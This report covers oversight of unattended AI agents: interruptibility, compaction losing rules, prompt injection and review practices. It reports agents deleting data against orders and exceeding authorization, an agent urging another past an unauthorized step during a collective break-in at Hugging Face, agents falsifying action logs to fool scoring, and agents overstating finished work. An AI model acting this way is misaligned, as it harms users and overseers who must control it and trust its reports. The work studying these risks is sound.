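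Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, calculates the value of a situation from the best action available there, even if the agent does something else. If a person forces the robot to shut down outside, carrying a box is still the best action, so going outside keeps its value. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent continues to explore enough. A similar algorithm, *Sarsa*, uses the action the agent actually takes, including a forced shutdown, so interruptions distort what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa fixes this by using the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

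They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. This proof addresses the concern that a very intelligent agent would necessarily resist being shut down. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the problem to several agents that learn at the same time.

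These results don't settle how to build a stop control for today's background agents. The language model in such an agent usually doesn't learn during a run, so cancelling the merges on Saturday won't teach it anything. But if its earlier training scored every interrupted task as a failure, the model might have learned to avoid interruptions, for instance by making its progress reports sound reassuring. Developers commonly train language models with policy-search methods, which adjust the model's behavior directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods can be made safely interruptible.

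A model might also avoid being stopped without having learned to, because it could work out from its instructions that a cancelled run won't finish the task.

The proofs also allow the agent to ignore some stop signals while it is learning, because constant interruptions could prevent it from exploring. But the chance that a signal works must rise toward 100%. Under one schedule that meets the conditions, it could be 90% on the agent's hundredth visit to a situation and 99% on its ten-thousandth. This would not be reliable enough for a manager who needs the first stop signal to work because customer records are at risk.

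Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns, so it doesn't cover half-finished payments, child agents or leftover credentials. Orseau and Armstrong leave a related problem for future work, in which an agent knows it will be interrupted every night at 2 a.m. The agent should accept the interruption and prepare for it. If the customer database closed at that hour and each merge took six minutes, the agent should start its last merge by 1:54.

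## What goes wrong over long unattended runs

In an unattended run, a mistake usually lasts until an automatic check catches it, somebody reviews the work or an outsider complains.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of a serious error and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one serious error in n actions is then 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 10% for 100 actions, 63% for 1,000, and over 99.99% for 10,000.

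Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes a harsher example from Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, who says that an agent that gets 95% of its steps right becomes "chaotic" over 20 steps. If one wrong step is enough to spoil the result, that agent succeeds 36% of the time.

One misunderstanding can cause many errors, so real errors aren't independent. Suppose the agent merging the sales manager's customer records reads "customer since" as the date someone last updated the record. It will keep the wrong phone number in every pair where it compares the two dates.

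If serious errors always came in batches of 50, the same average rate of 0.1% would affect only about one in 50 runs of 1,000 actions, but that run would contain 50 errors. The 63% figure can therefore overstate how often runs go wrong and understate how serious the failures are.

If an agent finds and repairs 90% of its errors before they do harm, the chance that at least one error remains after 1,000 independent actions falls from 63% to just under 10%. But an agent that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. If it still interprets "customer since" as the date of the last update, it will reread the records and conclude that it chose correctly.

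Starting again doesn't always help either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, normally runs each of its test tasks six times. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed all six times on fewer than 2% of tasks.

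### Success on short and long tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured how success changes with task length. They gave ten open-weight models three attempts at each of 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. The table shows how often the models succeeded completely, and the average partial score for each kind of work, where 1 means the agent completed every part.

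| Time a person would need | Complete success | Software score | Web research score | Document score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The rate of complete success fell by 24.3 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest. It fell most in software and hardly at all in document processing. Some documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes to process need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The number of steps that depend on one another probably matters more than how long the task takes a person.

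Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent, but they cite only two models. Their prediction for independent errors assumes that tasks in the 30-minute to 2-hour group take four times as many steps as the shortest tasks. Applied to all ten models, it gives an average success rate of about 46%. The actual average is 50.5%, and eight of the ten models do better than predicted. Success therefore declines as tasks get longer, but on average no faster than independent errors would cause.

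Some of the decline has causes other than accumulated mistakes. With one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent finished the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. The test program also ended any run that used too much text, which affects long tasks more. Results varied widely between models (DeepSeek V3 fell from 93% to 80%), and current models are stronger.

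Khanal and colleagues also tried giving the agents a notepad for important facts. On long tasks, it either lowered partial scores or made no difference for each of the ten models, perhaps because writing notes used up steps.

### Tasks that take a person a week

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

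METR published its latest update on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still do worse than people on open-ended work that calls for judgment.

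METR says that an agent's horizon measures task difficulty and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon of a week therefore doesn't mean that an agent can safely run alone for a week. A long run can also consist of easy tasks. By METR's definition, 1,000 separate one-hour problems are not a 1,000-hour task, so merging 300 pairs of records over a weekend is a short task repeated 300 times. The horizon is little help in predicting whether the agent will still follow the manager's rules on the 250th pair.

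A 50% success rate is also too low for most unattended work. If failures came at a constant rate per hour of human work, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 13-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one.

Cheating makes the measurements harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the time horizon it measured depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. According to R&D World, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust. A user who comes back after a weekend has the same difficulty, because a task that the agent faked may look finished.

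### Early mistakes that later work builds on

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early test of long runs, a model operates a simulated vending machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. It told a helper agent to restock the machine, but there was nothing to stock. Claude took this for a system failure, searched for a support team that didn't exist and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging fees, Claude sent emails about unauthorized charges.

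Most of these steps would make some sense if the previous conclusion were true. A person who checked the stock on the first day could have told the agent to wait for the delivery, but by the end they would have had to correct a chain of beliefs.

Newer simulations are more demanding. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and includes hostile suppliers, according to *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan and colleagues, 2026), whose own test covers up to four online stores that share a warehouse. *AutoVend* (2026) attributes the interest in such tests to the fact that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them. An oversized order in the first week may look harmless until the money runs out, so even an attentive user could miss the mistake.

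A progress report that counts merges wouldn't show the misread date column in the customer database. The manager might hear about it on Tuesday, when a salesperson dials a dead number. A ten-minute comparison of the first five merges with the originals on Friday evening would probably have caught it.

### Instructions lost when the text is shortened

*Compaction* means summarizing older text to make room in the context window. Programs usually request a summary that helps the model continue, so the summary mainly covers the goal, progress and next steps. A rule such as "don't delete anything until I confirm" is none of these, so the summary can easily omit it.

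Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported in February 2026 that an OpenClaw agent had lost her instruction to ask for confirmation before acting on her email. The agent had worked well for weeks in a test inbox, but according to Goldman, it deleted everything in her real inbox after losing the instruction.

The agent ran on a small computer that Yue owned, so it wasn't strictly a background agent. She noticed the deletions as they happened and had to run to the machine to stop them, but a user who was asleep would have found an empty inbox in the morning. Goldman doesn't report whether Yue got the emails back.

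Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until they said so. After about 100,000 tokens (units of text, each a little shorter than a word), the program compacted the conversation. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, without approving any deletion.

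In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The instruction appeared in only 25 of the summaries, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the 75 where it was missing. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, and repeating the instruction may not fully correct that.

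In a larger set of tests with several models, summaries kept an average of 17% of the users' rules. They kept many more in short conversations, about 90% in one setting with 10,000 tokens. The researchers also collected 126 rules that programmers had written in real requests for code changes, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

Compaction also affects some kinds of rules more than others. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on requests that broke a rule given earlier in the session. The models never complied while the full rule was in view, but they complied 30% of the time after compaction. Compliance rose by 50 percentage points when the request broke a company policy, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. It rose by only 6 points when the request broke a general safety norm, such as not revealing someone's social security number, because models tend to refuse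 those requests anyway. "Archive the leftovers and delete nothing" is more like a company policy, so it is vulnerable to compaction.

Chen deliberately used short summaries, so 30% isn't an estimate for ordinary products. The evidence on the cause is clearer than the evidence on frequency. Violations occurred in 38% of cases where a judging model found that the rule was missing from the summary, and in none where it found that the rule was still there.

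In both studies, the remedy was to store rules separately and add them back after each compaction. This kept over 90% of the rules in the tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. In Chen's main tests, it eliminated the violations and added about 47 tokens. Rules in the system message, a block of instructions that many programs never shorten, were also safe. Anyone relying on a rule over a long run should check whether the product protects it in one of these ways.

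### Drift from the assigned goal

An agent can also drift from its goal while the instruction is still in its context. Arike and colleagues measured this over more than 100,000 tokens in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones, or had them temporarily pursue a different goal as a means to the first. All the agents drifted more in long settings where they had to adapt and faced pressure to change course. The researchers found signs that agents increasingly copied the pattern of their own recent actions as the context grew longer.

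More recent agents resist goal drift better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund, and recent models largely kept to that goal even under pressure.

Drift from the assigned task is hard to notice because each step can look useful. An agent assigned to merge duplicate records might start correcting the spelling of company names, then standardize addresses, and by Sunday be rewriting salespeople's notes about their customers. A manager who checked every few hours would see that the agent had moved on to different work, but one who only read a report on Monday might mistake the extra work for thoroughness unless they compared it with the original assignment.

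### Actions beyond what the user authorized

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when an agent with a legitimate task does something it has no permission to do. In a simulated workplace, they varied whether the task was urgent, whether the agent could still see the rule about what it was allowed to do, and whether its tools would let it break that rule. The agent always had a permitted way to finish the task. A run counted as a violation only if the forbidden action took effect in the simulation.

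In the main experiment, which covered 1,200 runs and five models, the violation rate reached 55% when the rule was missing and the forbidden action was available. The rate was 62% in ten further kinds of work. When the researchers put the rule back and changed nothing else, the rate fell to zero. In a separate comparison, the rate was 0% with summaries that kept the rule and 87% with summaries that left it out.

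The researchers removed the rules deliberately, so these figures measure what happens after an agent loses a rule, not how often agents lose one. They call the violations "loss of control", which is rather strong for an agent that no longer knows an action is forbidden. A new employee who never heard the rule might do the same. No violations occurred when no forbidden action was available. That is true almost by definition, but it is still the most practical result for an unattended run, because it supports giving the agent a service account without delete permission.

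Agents also break rules that users have just given them. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Lemkin was working with the agent himself and soon discovered the loss. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit then announced that it would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

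Deletions can go unnoticed for much longer when nobody is watching. If the agent deletes the leftover customer records against the manager's instructions, the database will look tidier on Monday, and the manager may not discover the loss until someone needs an old order in March.

### Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

Prompt injection becomes more dangerous over a long run because the agent reads more material from outsiders. All 720 of Trajectory Labs' attempts against Claude Code's auto mode failed, but that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that met 100 independent attempts over several months would have about a one-in-three chance of falling for at least one.

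Attackers can also exploit compaction by planting text meant to make the summary omit a legitimate rule, so that the agent later does something it would have refused. In Chen's *Governance Decay* experiments, a fixed attack of this kind led to violations in 28% of cases, about the same as the 30% after ordinary compaction. The attack added nothing on average because the summaries already dropped so many rules. When Chen optimized the attack, however, it worked on every model tested, including one whose violation rate rose from 0% under the fixed attack to 65%.

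A user watching the agent might notice that it changed its plan right after opening a strange email. In an unattended run, the agent could read the email on Friday and act on it on Sunday. By then the summary may list the attacker's request as one of the agent's own next steps, without its source, which also makes the cause harder to trace.

### Loops and their cost

An agent that can't finish may keep repeating the same step. Suppose the customer database rejects a merge at 7 p.m. on Friday and the agent tries again every 30 seconds until 8:30 a.m. on Monday. It will make 7,380 attempts, which cost $369 at five cents each. A user who was watching would have stopped it after two or three.

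Software can catch the simplest loops. Khanal and colleagues ended a run if the agent used the same tool with the same inputs three times within six steps. This rule wouldn't catch the vending machine agent, which kept writing new emails about the same imaginary emergency. A limit on time without measurable progress, such as two hours with no completed merge, would catch more of these cases.

Khanal and colleagues also looked for what they call *meltdown*, when an agent stops working systematically and switches between tools haphazardly. They detected it from a sudden rise in the variety of tools used over five actions. The strongest models melted down most often, in up to 19% of runs, which the researchers attribute to these models' more ambitious plans. The measure could also flag an agent that has moved on to a new phase of its work, so it is better suited to alerting someone than to ending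 the run.

### Agents that reinforce one another's mistakes

Background agents often continue work that another agent began, or rely on reports from child agents. The hedge fund agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* resisted direct pressure, but when they received the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from its goal, they often drifted too. So if a company uses a cheap model for the first hours of a run and a better one for the rest, the better model may continue the cheap model's drift instead of correcting it.

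Adding reviewers helps less if they share a source of error. Suppose three agents check whether two records belong to the same firm, and each misses a wrong merge 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases. If all three rely on the same mistaken note about what "customer since" means, the figure could be close to 20%. Their agreement would also make the manager less likely to look closely.

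### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had authorized them to find and exploit weaknesses in test software inside isolated sandboxes without internet access, but not to contact one another, go online or access another company's systems. Because the tests were meant to measure the models' abilities, OpenAI applied fewer safeguards than it does for customers, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

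Many agents had tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and almost all the tasks the agents later discussed with one another came from this group. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of reporting failure. On July 8, one agent found a way to leave a message where other agents could read it, and used it to ask for help.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the test scored them.

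The agents kept going because they mistakenly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, which OpenAI's version didn't do. Many already had the correct answer and kept working for days for no gain. Some drifted from their own tasks to whatever seemed useful to the group. One agent paused because it recognized that the next step was unauthorized, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

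Ying and colleagues found no violations when their agents could see the rule. In this incident, however, many agents understood that the attack was out of bounds and took part anyway, so restoring lost instructions wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI thinks earlier training had rewarded similar cheating, and it also blames the lack of a safe way for agents to give up. The incident doesn't show how often a customer's agent would behave this way, because these were unusually persistent models working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards.

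OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know about the board or realize how much the agents were communicating. Staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, but the tests resumed and the agents soon built another.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first, when its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, connected several suspicious signals. The company disclosed the attack on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, eleven days after the first message on the new board. That same day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI linked the two events on July 20.

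Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. Much of the intrusion happened over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI locked away the main model responsible, delayed some training and tightened isolation and monitoring. Neither company could undo the exposure of private data, some of which the agents had copied to a public page.

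Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. They didn't examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so that part relies on OpenAI's account.

The investigators also found that the agents had tried to fool the scoring program by falsifying the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, some of the recorded commands were not the ones the agent had run.

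## Checking the work afterwards

Falsified records matter because a person who didn't watch a run has little to judge it by except the changes the agent made, the agent's report and the log. Reviewing these afterwards is the main human check on most unattended runs.

### Proposed changes and finished actions

Review is most useful before the work takes effect. In one of Anthropic's examples, a scheduled task checks each week for documentation that recent code changes have made out of date. It opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge changes into the main version of a project, and an editor decides whether to accept it. If the agent has misunderstood something, the editor can reject the proposal before any reader sees the mistake.

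Another example agent labels new bug reports every weeknight, assigns them to programmers and posts a summary to Slack. By the time the team reads the summary in the morning, the assignments are already in place. A wrong label is easy to fix, but a wrong payment or customer email is harder to undo. If an agent emails 40 customers the wrong price at 2 a.m. on Saturday, a review on Monday can help the team apologize and prevent a repeat, but some customers may already have ordered at that price.

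Developers can have the agent propose some of these actions instead of taking them. The agent can save emails as drafts, or prepare a batch of payments for somebody to release. A manager who sees all 40 emails together is more likely to notice the wrong price. But the drafts stay unsent until someone reads them, so this only suits messages that can wait.

### What "Succeeded" means

A status of "Succeeded" on a Claude scheduled task shows only that the session ended without a reported failure. Suppose a task is to write a weekly sales report and email it to the team, but somebody has removed the email connector. Claude writes the report, finds that it can't send it, and ends the session normally. The run history lists a success. The missing connector appears only in the transcript, as do blocked network requests.

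The label can also make a successful run look unsuccessful. If a user archives the run's session, its status changes to "Cancelled", although the work itself has not changed.

Users can ask Claude why a run did nothing, and it will read the run's log for errors and denied permissions. This is convenient, but the answer is another account from a model. If the run was supposed to email a sales report to the team, for example, their inboxes are better evidence of whether it went out.

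### How often agents overstate their work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fit in each model's context window, and the instructions asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

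In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. The extra misses came from unread lines, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that somebody had to look at the remaining files.

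These rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. All five tasks were file reviews, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined coding agents' reports from real programming sessions in the SWE-chat collection. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's work, and 57 contained three or more. They don't present the 37% as an estimate for the whole collection. Their standard is broad, since a single wrong claim in a long and otherwise accurate report counts.

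Many false claims accompany real work, which makes them harder to spot. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". The pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on an older version of the software. Running the tests again wouldn't have revealed either problem.

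Yang and colleagues also studied cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the error. Resolving these cases took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user. The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes (median 5.6), not counting the time users spent reading and replying. These figures don't include errors that nobody noticed.

Software can catch many false claims before a report reaches the user. The same researchers built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the log of the agent's work. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and the researchers had also marked 91% of the claims it flagged. When they simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, the figures were 60% and 79%. But the detector can only be as accurate as the log it reads, and the test relied on the researchers' judgments of which claims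 were false.

### How much of the work people review

On public code projects, people often leave no sign that they reviewed an agent's work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review. Other agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest. People took part in reviewing 5,350 pull requests, or about 16% of the total. The share that people reviewed is probably higher, because a maintainer can read a change without commenting on it.

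*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that pull requests are increasing faster than people's capacity to review them, and that this has led to more shallow review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people go through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers take more care or that the code needs more repairs.

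A long discussion doesn't prove that a person looked closely at the work either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that automated comments can make it seem that more effort went into a review than actually did.

None of these studies measures how many mistakes human reviewers catch in finished agent work, and none is equivalent to Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that existing research reveals little about how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes.

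A reviewer with limited time can check a random sample. Suppose 13 of the 260 clear merges in the customer database are wrong. If the sales manager checks 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 80%. If only one merge is wrong, the chance falls to 12%.

Rare mistakes call for checks that cover every record. For example, a program could compare each customer's account credit with the total in the saved originals, allowing for purchases made since. That would reveal any credit the agent lost or added twice, but not whether two merged customers were separate branches. The manager should therefore also look directly at the pairs most likely to be branches.

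### What a useful record contains

A count of completed merges gives the manager little to check. A more useful record would connect each change with the reason for it and the means of reversing it:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Merged records 4107 and 5822 on Saturday at 9:12 a.m. The database confirmed the merge. |
| Assumption | Records with the same name, address and phone number belong to one customer. |
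| Question and answer | Asked on Friday whether 25 other pairs were branches. The manager answered "yes" on Monday. |
| Blocked action | Tried to open the invoicing system to check an address. The system refused access, so the address remains unconfirmed. |
| Change | Record 4107 now has the email address from record 5822. |
| How to undo it | Restore both records from the saved copies, then assign any newer orders by hand. |

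If the assumption about matching details turns out to be wrong, the manager can use its entry to search for every merge that relied on it. The blocked action shows which part of the work the agent couldn't verify. The instructions for undoing a merge need a date, because they become harder to follow with each new order.

Yang and colleagues recommend that agents report what they checked, under which conditions, and what they haven't verified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze when the user tried it. To be accurate, the agent should have reported that the test with the stand-in succeeded and that it hadn't checked startup in the real program.

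OpenAI said in April that the workspace agent logs for Enterprise and Edu customers include the start and end of each run, the agent's messages, its requests to connected apps, changes to triggers, and anything the agent reads from or writes to its memory. Administrators can also get a trace of every run and a history of changes to every agent.

OpenAI's list has no separate entry for assumptions or for ways to undo a change. The agent may mention an assumption in its messages, and a builder can write instructions that ask the agent for both its assumptions and ways to undo its changes. OpenAI advises administrators to set expectations for review and rollback before they widely release agents that can change outside systems. Builders can republish an earlier version of an agent, but this doesn't undo anything the agent did.

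The same event can appear more than once in these logs because OpenAI guarantees that each event arrives at least once. A reviewer who sees two identical $200 refunds should compare their event identifiers before concluding that the agent paid twice.

### Why a log can't prevent what it records

OpenAI says that 99% of events reach the log in under 30 minutes. At that rate, about ten events in a run of 1,000 would take longer. An email arrives within seconds, so the customer may have read it before an administrator can see that the agent sent it. Once the entry appears in the log, a person or a monitoring program must still notice it and respond.

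A log can still help people stop an agent from repeating a mistake. If they take 30 minutes to notice the mistake, an agent that merges ten times an hour could make about five more wrong merges, and one that makes a change every second could make 1,800 more wrong changes. Preventing the first mistake requires a control that applies before the agent acts, such as an approval request or an account without permission to delete.

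OpenAI exports the logs as files that nobody can alter later, but an entry may have been false from the start. A reviewer should therefore compare the agent's log with records the agent can't write to, such as the database's change history. If the agent uses the manager's account, however, that history may not show which of them made a change.

### Who answers for an unattended action

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises companies in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that the organizations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and recording whether the agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular user.

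Several people in a company may share this responsibility. PwC Singapore, whose agents draft sections of internal reports, makes one person accountable for each use of the system and for ensuring human oversight. A technical team designs and monitors the agents, and staff must review and approve a draft before using it.

For the customer database, the sales manager might be responsible for the merging rules, the IT department for the agent's permissions, and the accounting colleague for the addresses they settled. The company should assign these responsibilities before the run, because otherwise each may assume that another is checking the results.

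### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use, according to the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*. The European Commission's *Article 14* page includes the ability to override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

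According to an explanatory passage of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system should also have built-in limits that it can't override, where appropriate.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems without changing the article's wording. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. For AI covered by certain EU product safety laws, such as those on medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

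Systems already on the market when the rules take effect generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Running unattended doesn't make an agent high-risk under the EU AI Act. Sifting job applications is a high-risk use, but merging customer records probably isn't. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) describes draft guidelines, published by the European Commission on May 19, under which adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the guidelines aren't strictly binding but will influence how regulators classify systems.

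A company that builds its own agent for sifting applications may take on the duties of a provider, which include designing the system for human oversight. A company that only uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it.

A review on Monday can't satisfy Article 14 on its own, because nobody can interrupt a run that has already finished. But the article doesn't specify how quickly someone must be able to step in over a weekend.

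### Guidance in Singapore

Singapore's framework covers many more agents but isn't binding. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance for organizations. The framework covers agents based on generative AI, whether a company builds or buys them. IMDA last updated it on June 5.

IMDA recommends defining which actions need human approval and suggests including irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. If the supervisors are unreachable, the system should deny the action by default. If every message needed approval, an unattended agent couldn't send even a routine email while its supervisors were unreachable, so companies need to decide which messages are risky enough to justify the delay.

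The framework prioritizes monitoring high-risk activities, such as database updates and financial transactions. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require pausing the agent until a person has assessed it. Companies should also prevent anyone from deleting records of failures.

IMDA recommends auditing the human reviewers too, by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they decide. Few rejections and fast decisions may mean that the reviewers are careless or that the agent is reliable. A company could find out which by planting a few known mistakes in the work and counting how many its reviewers find, much as Anthropic did with its testers.
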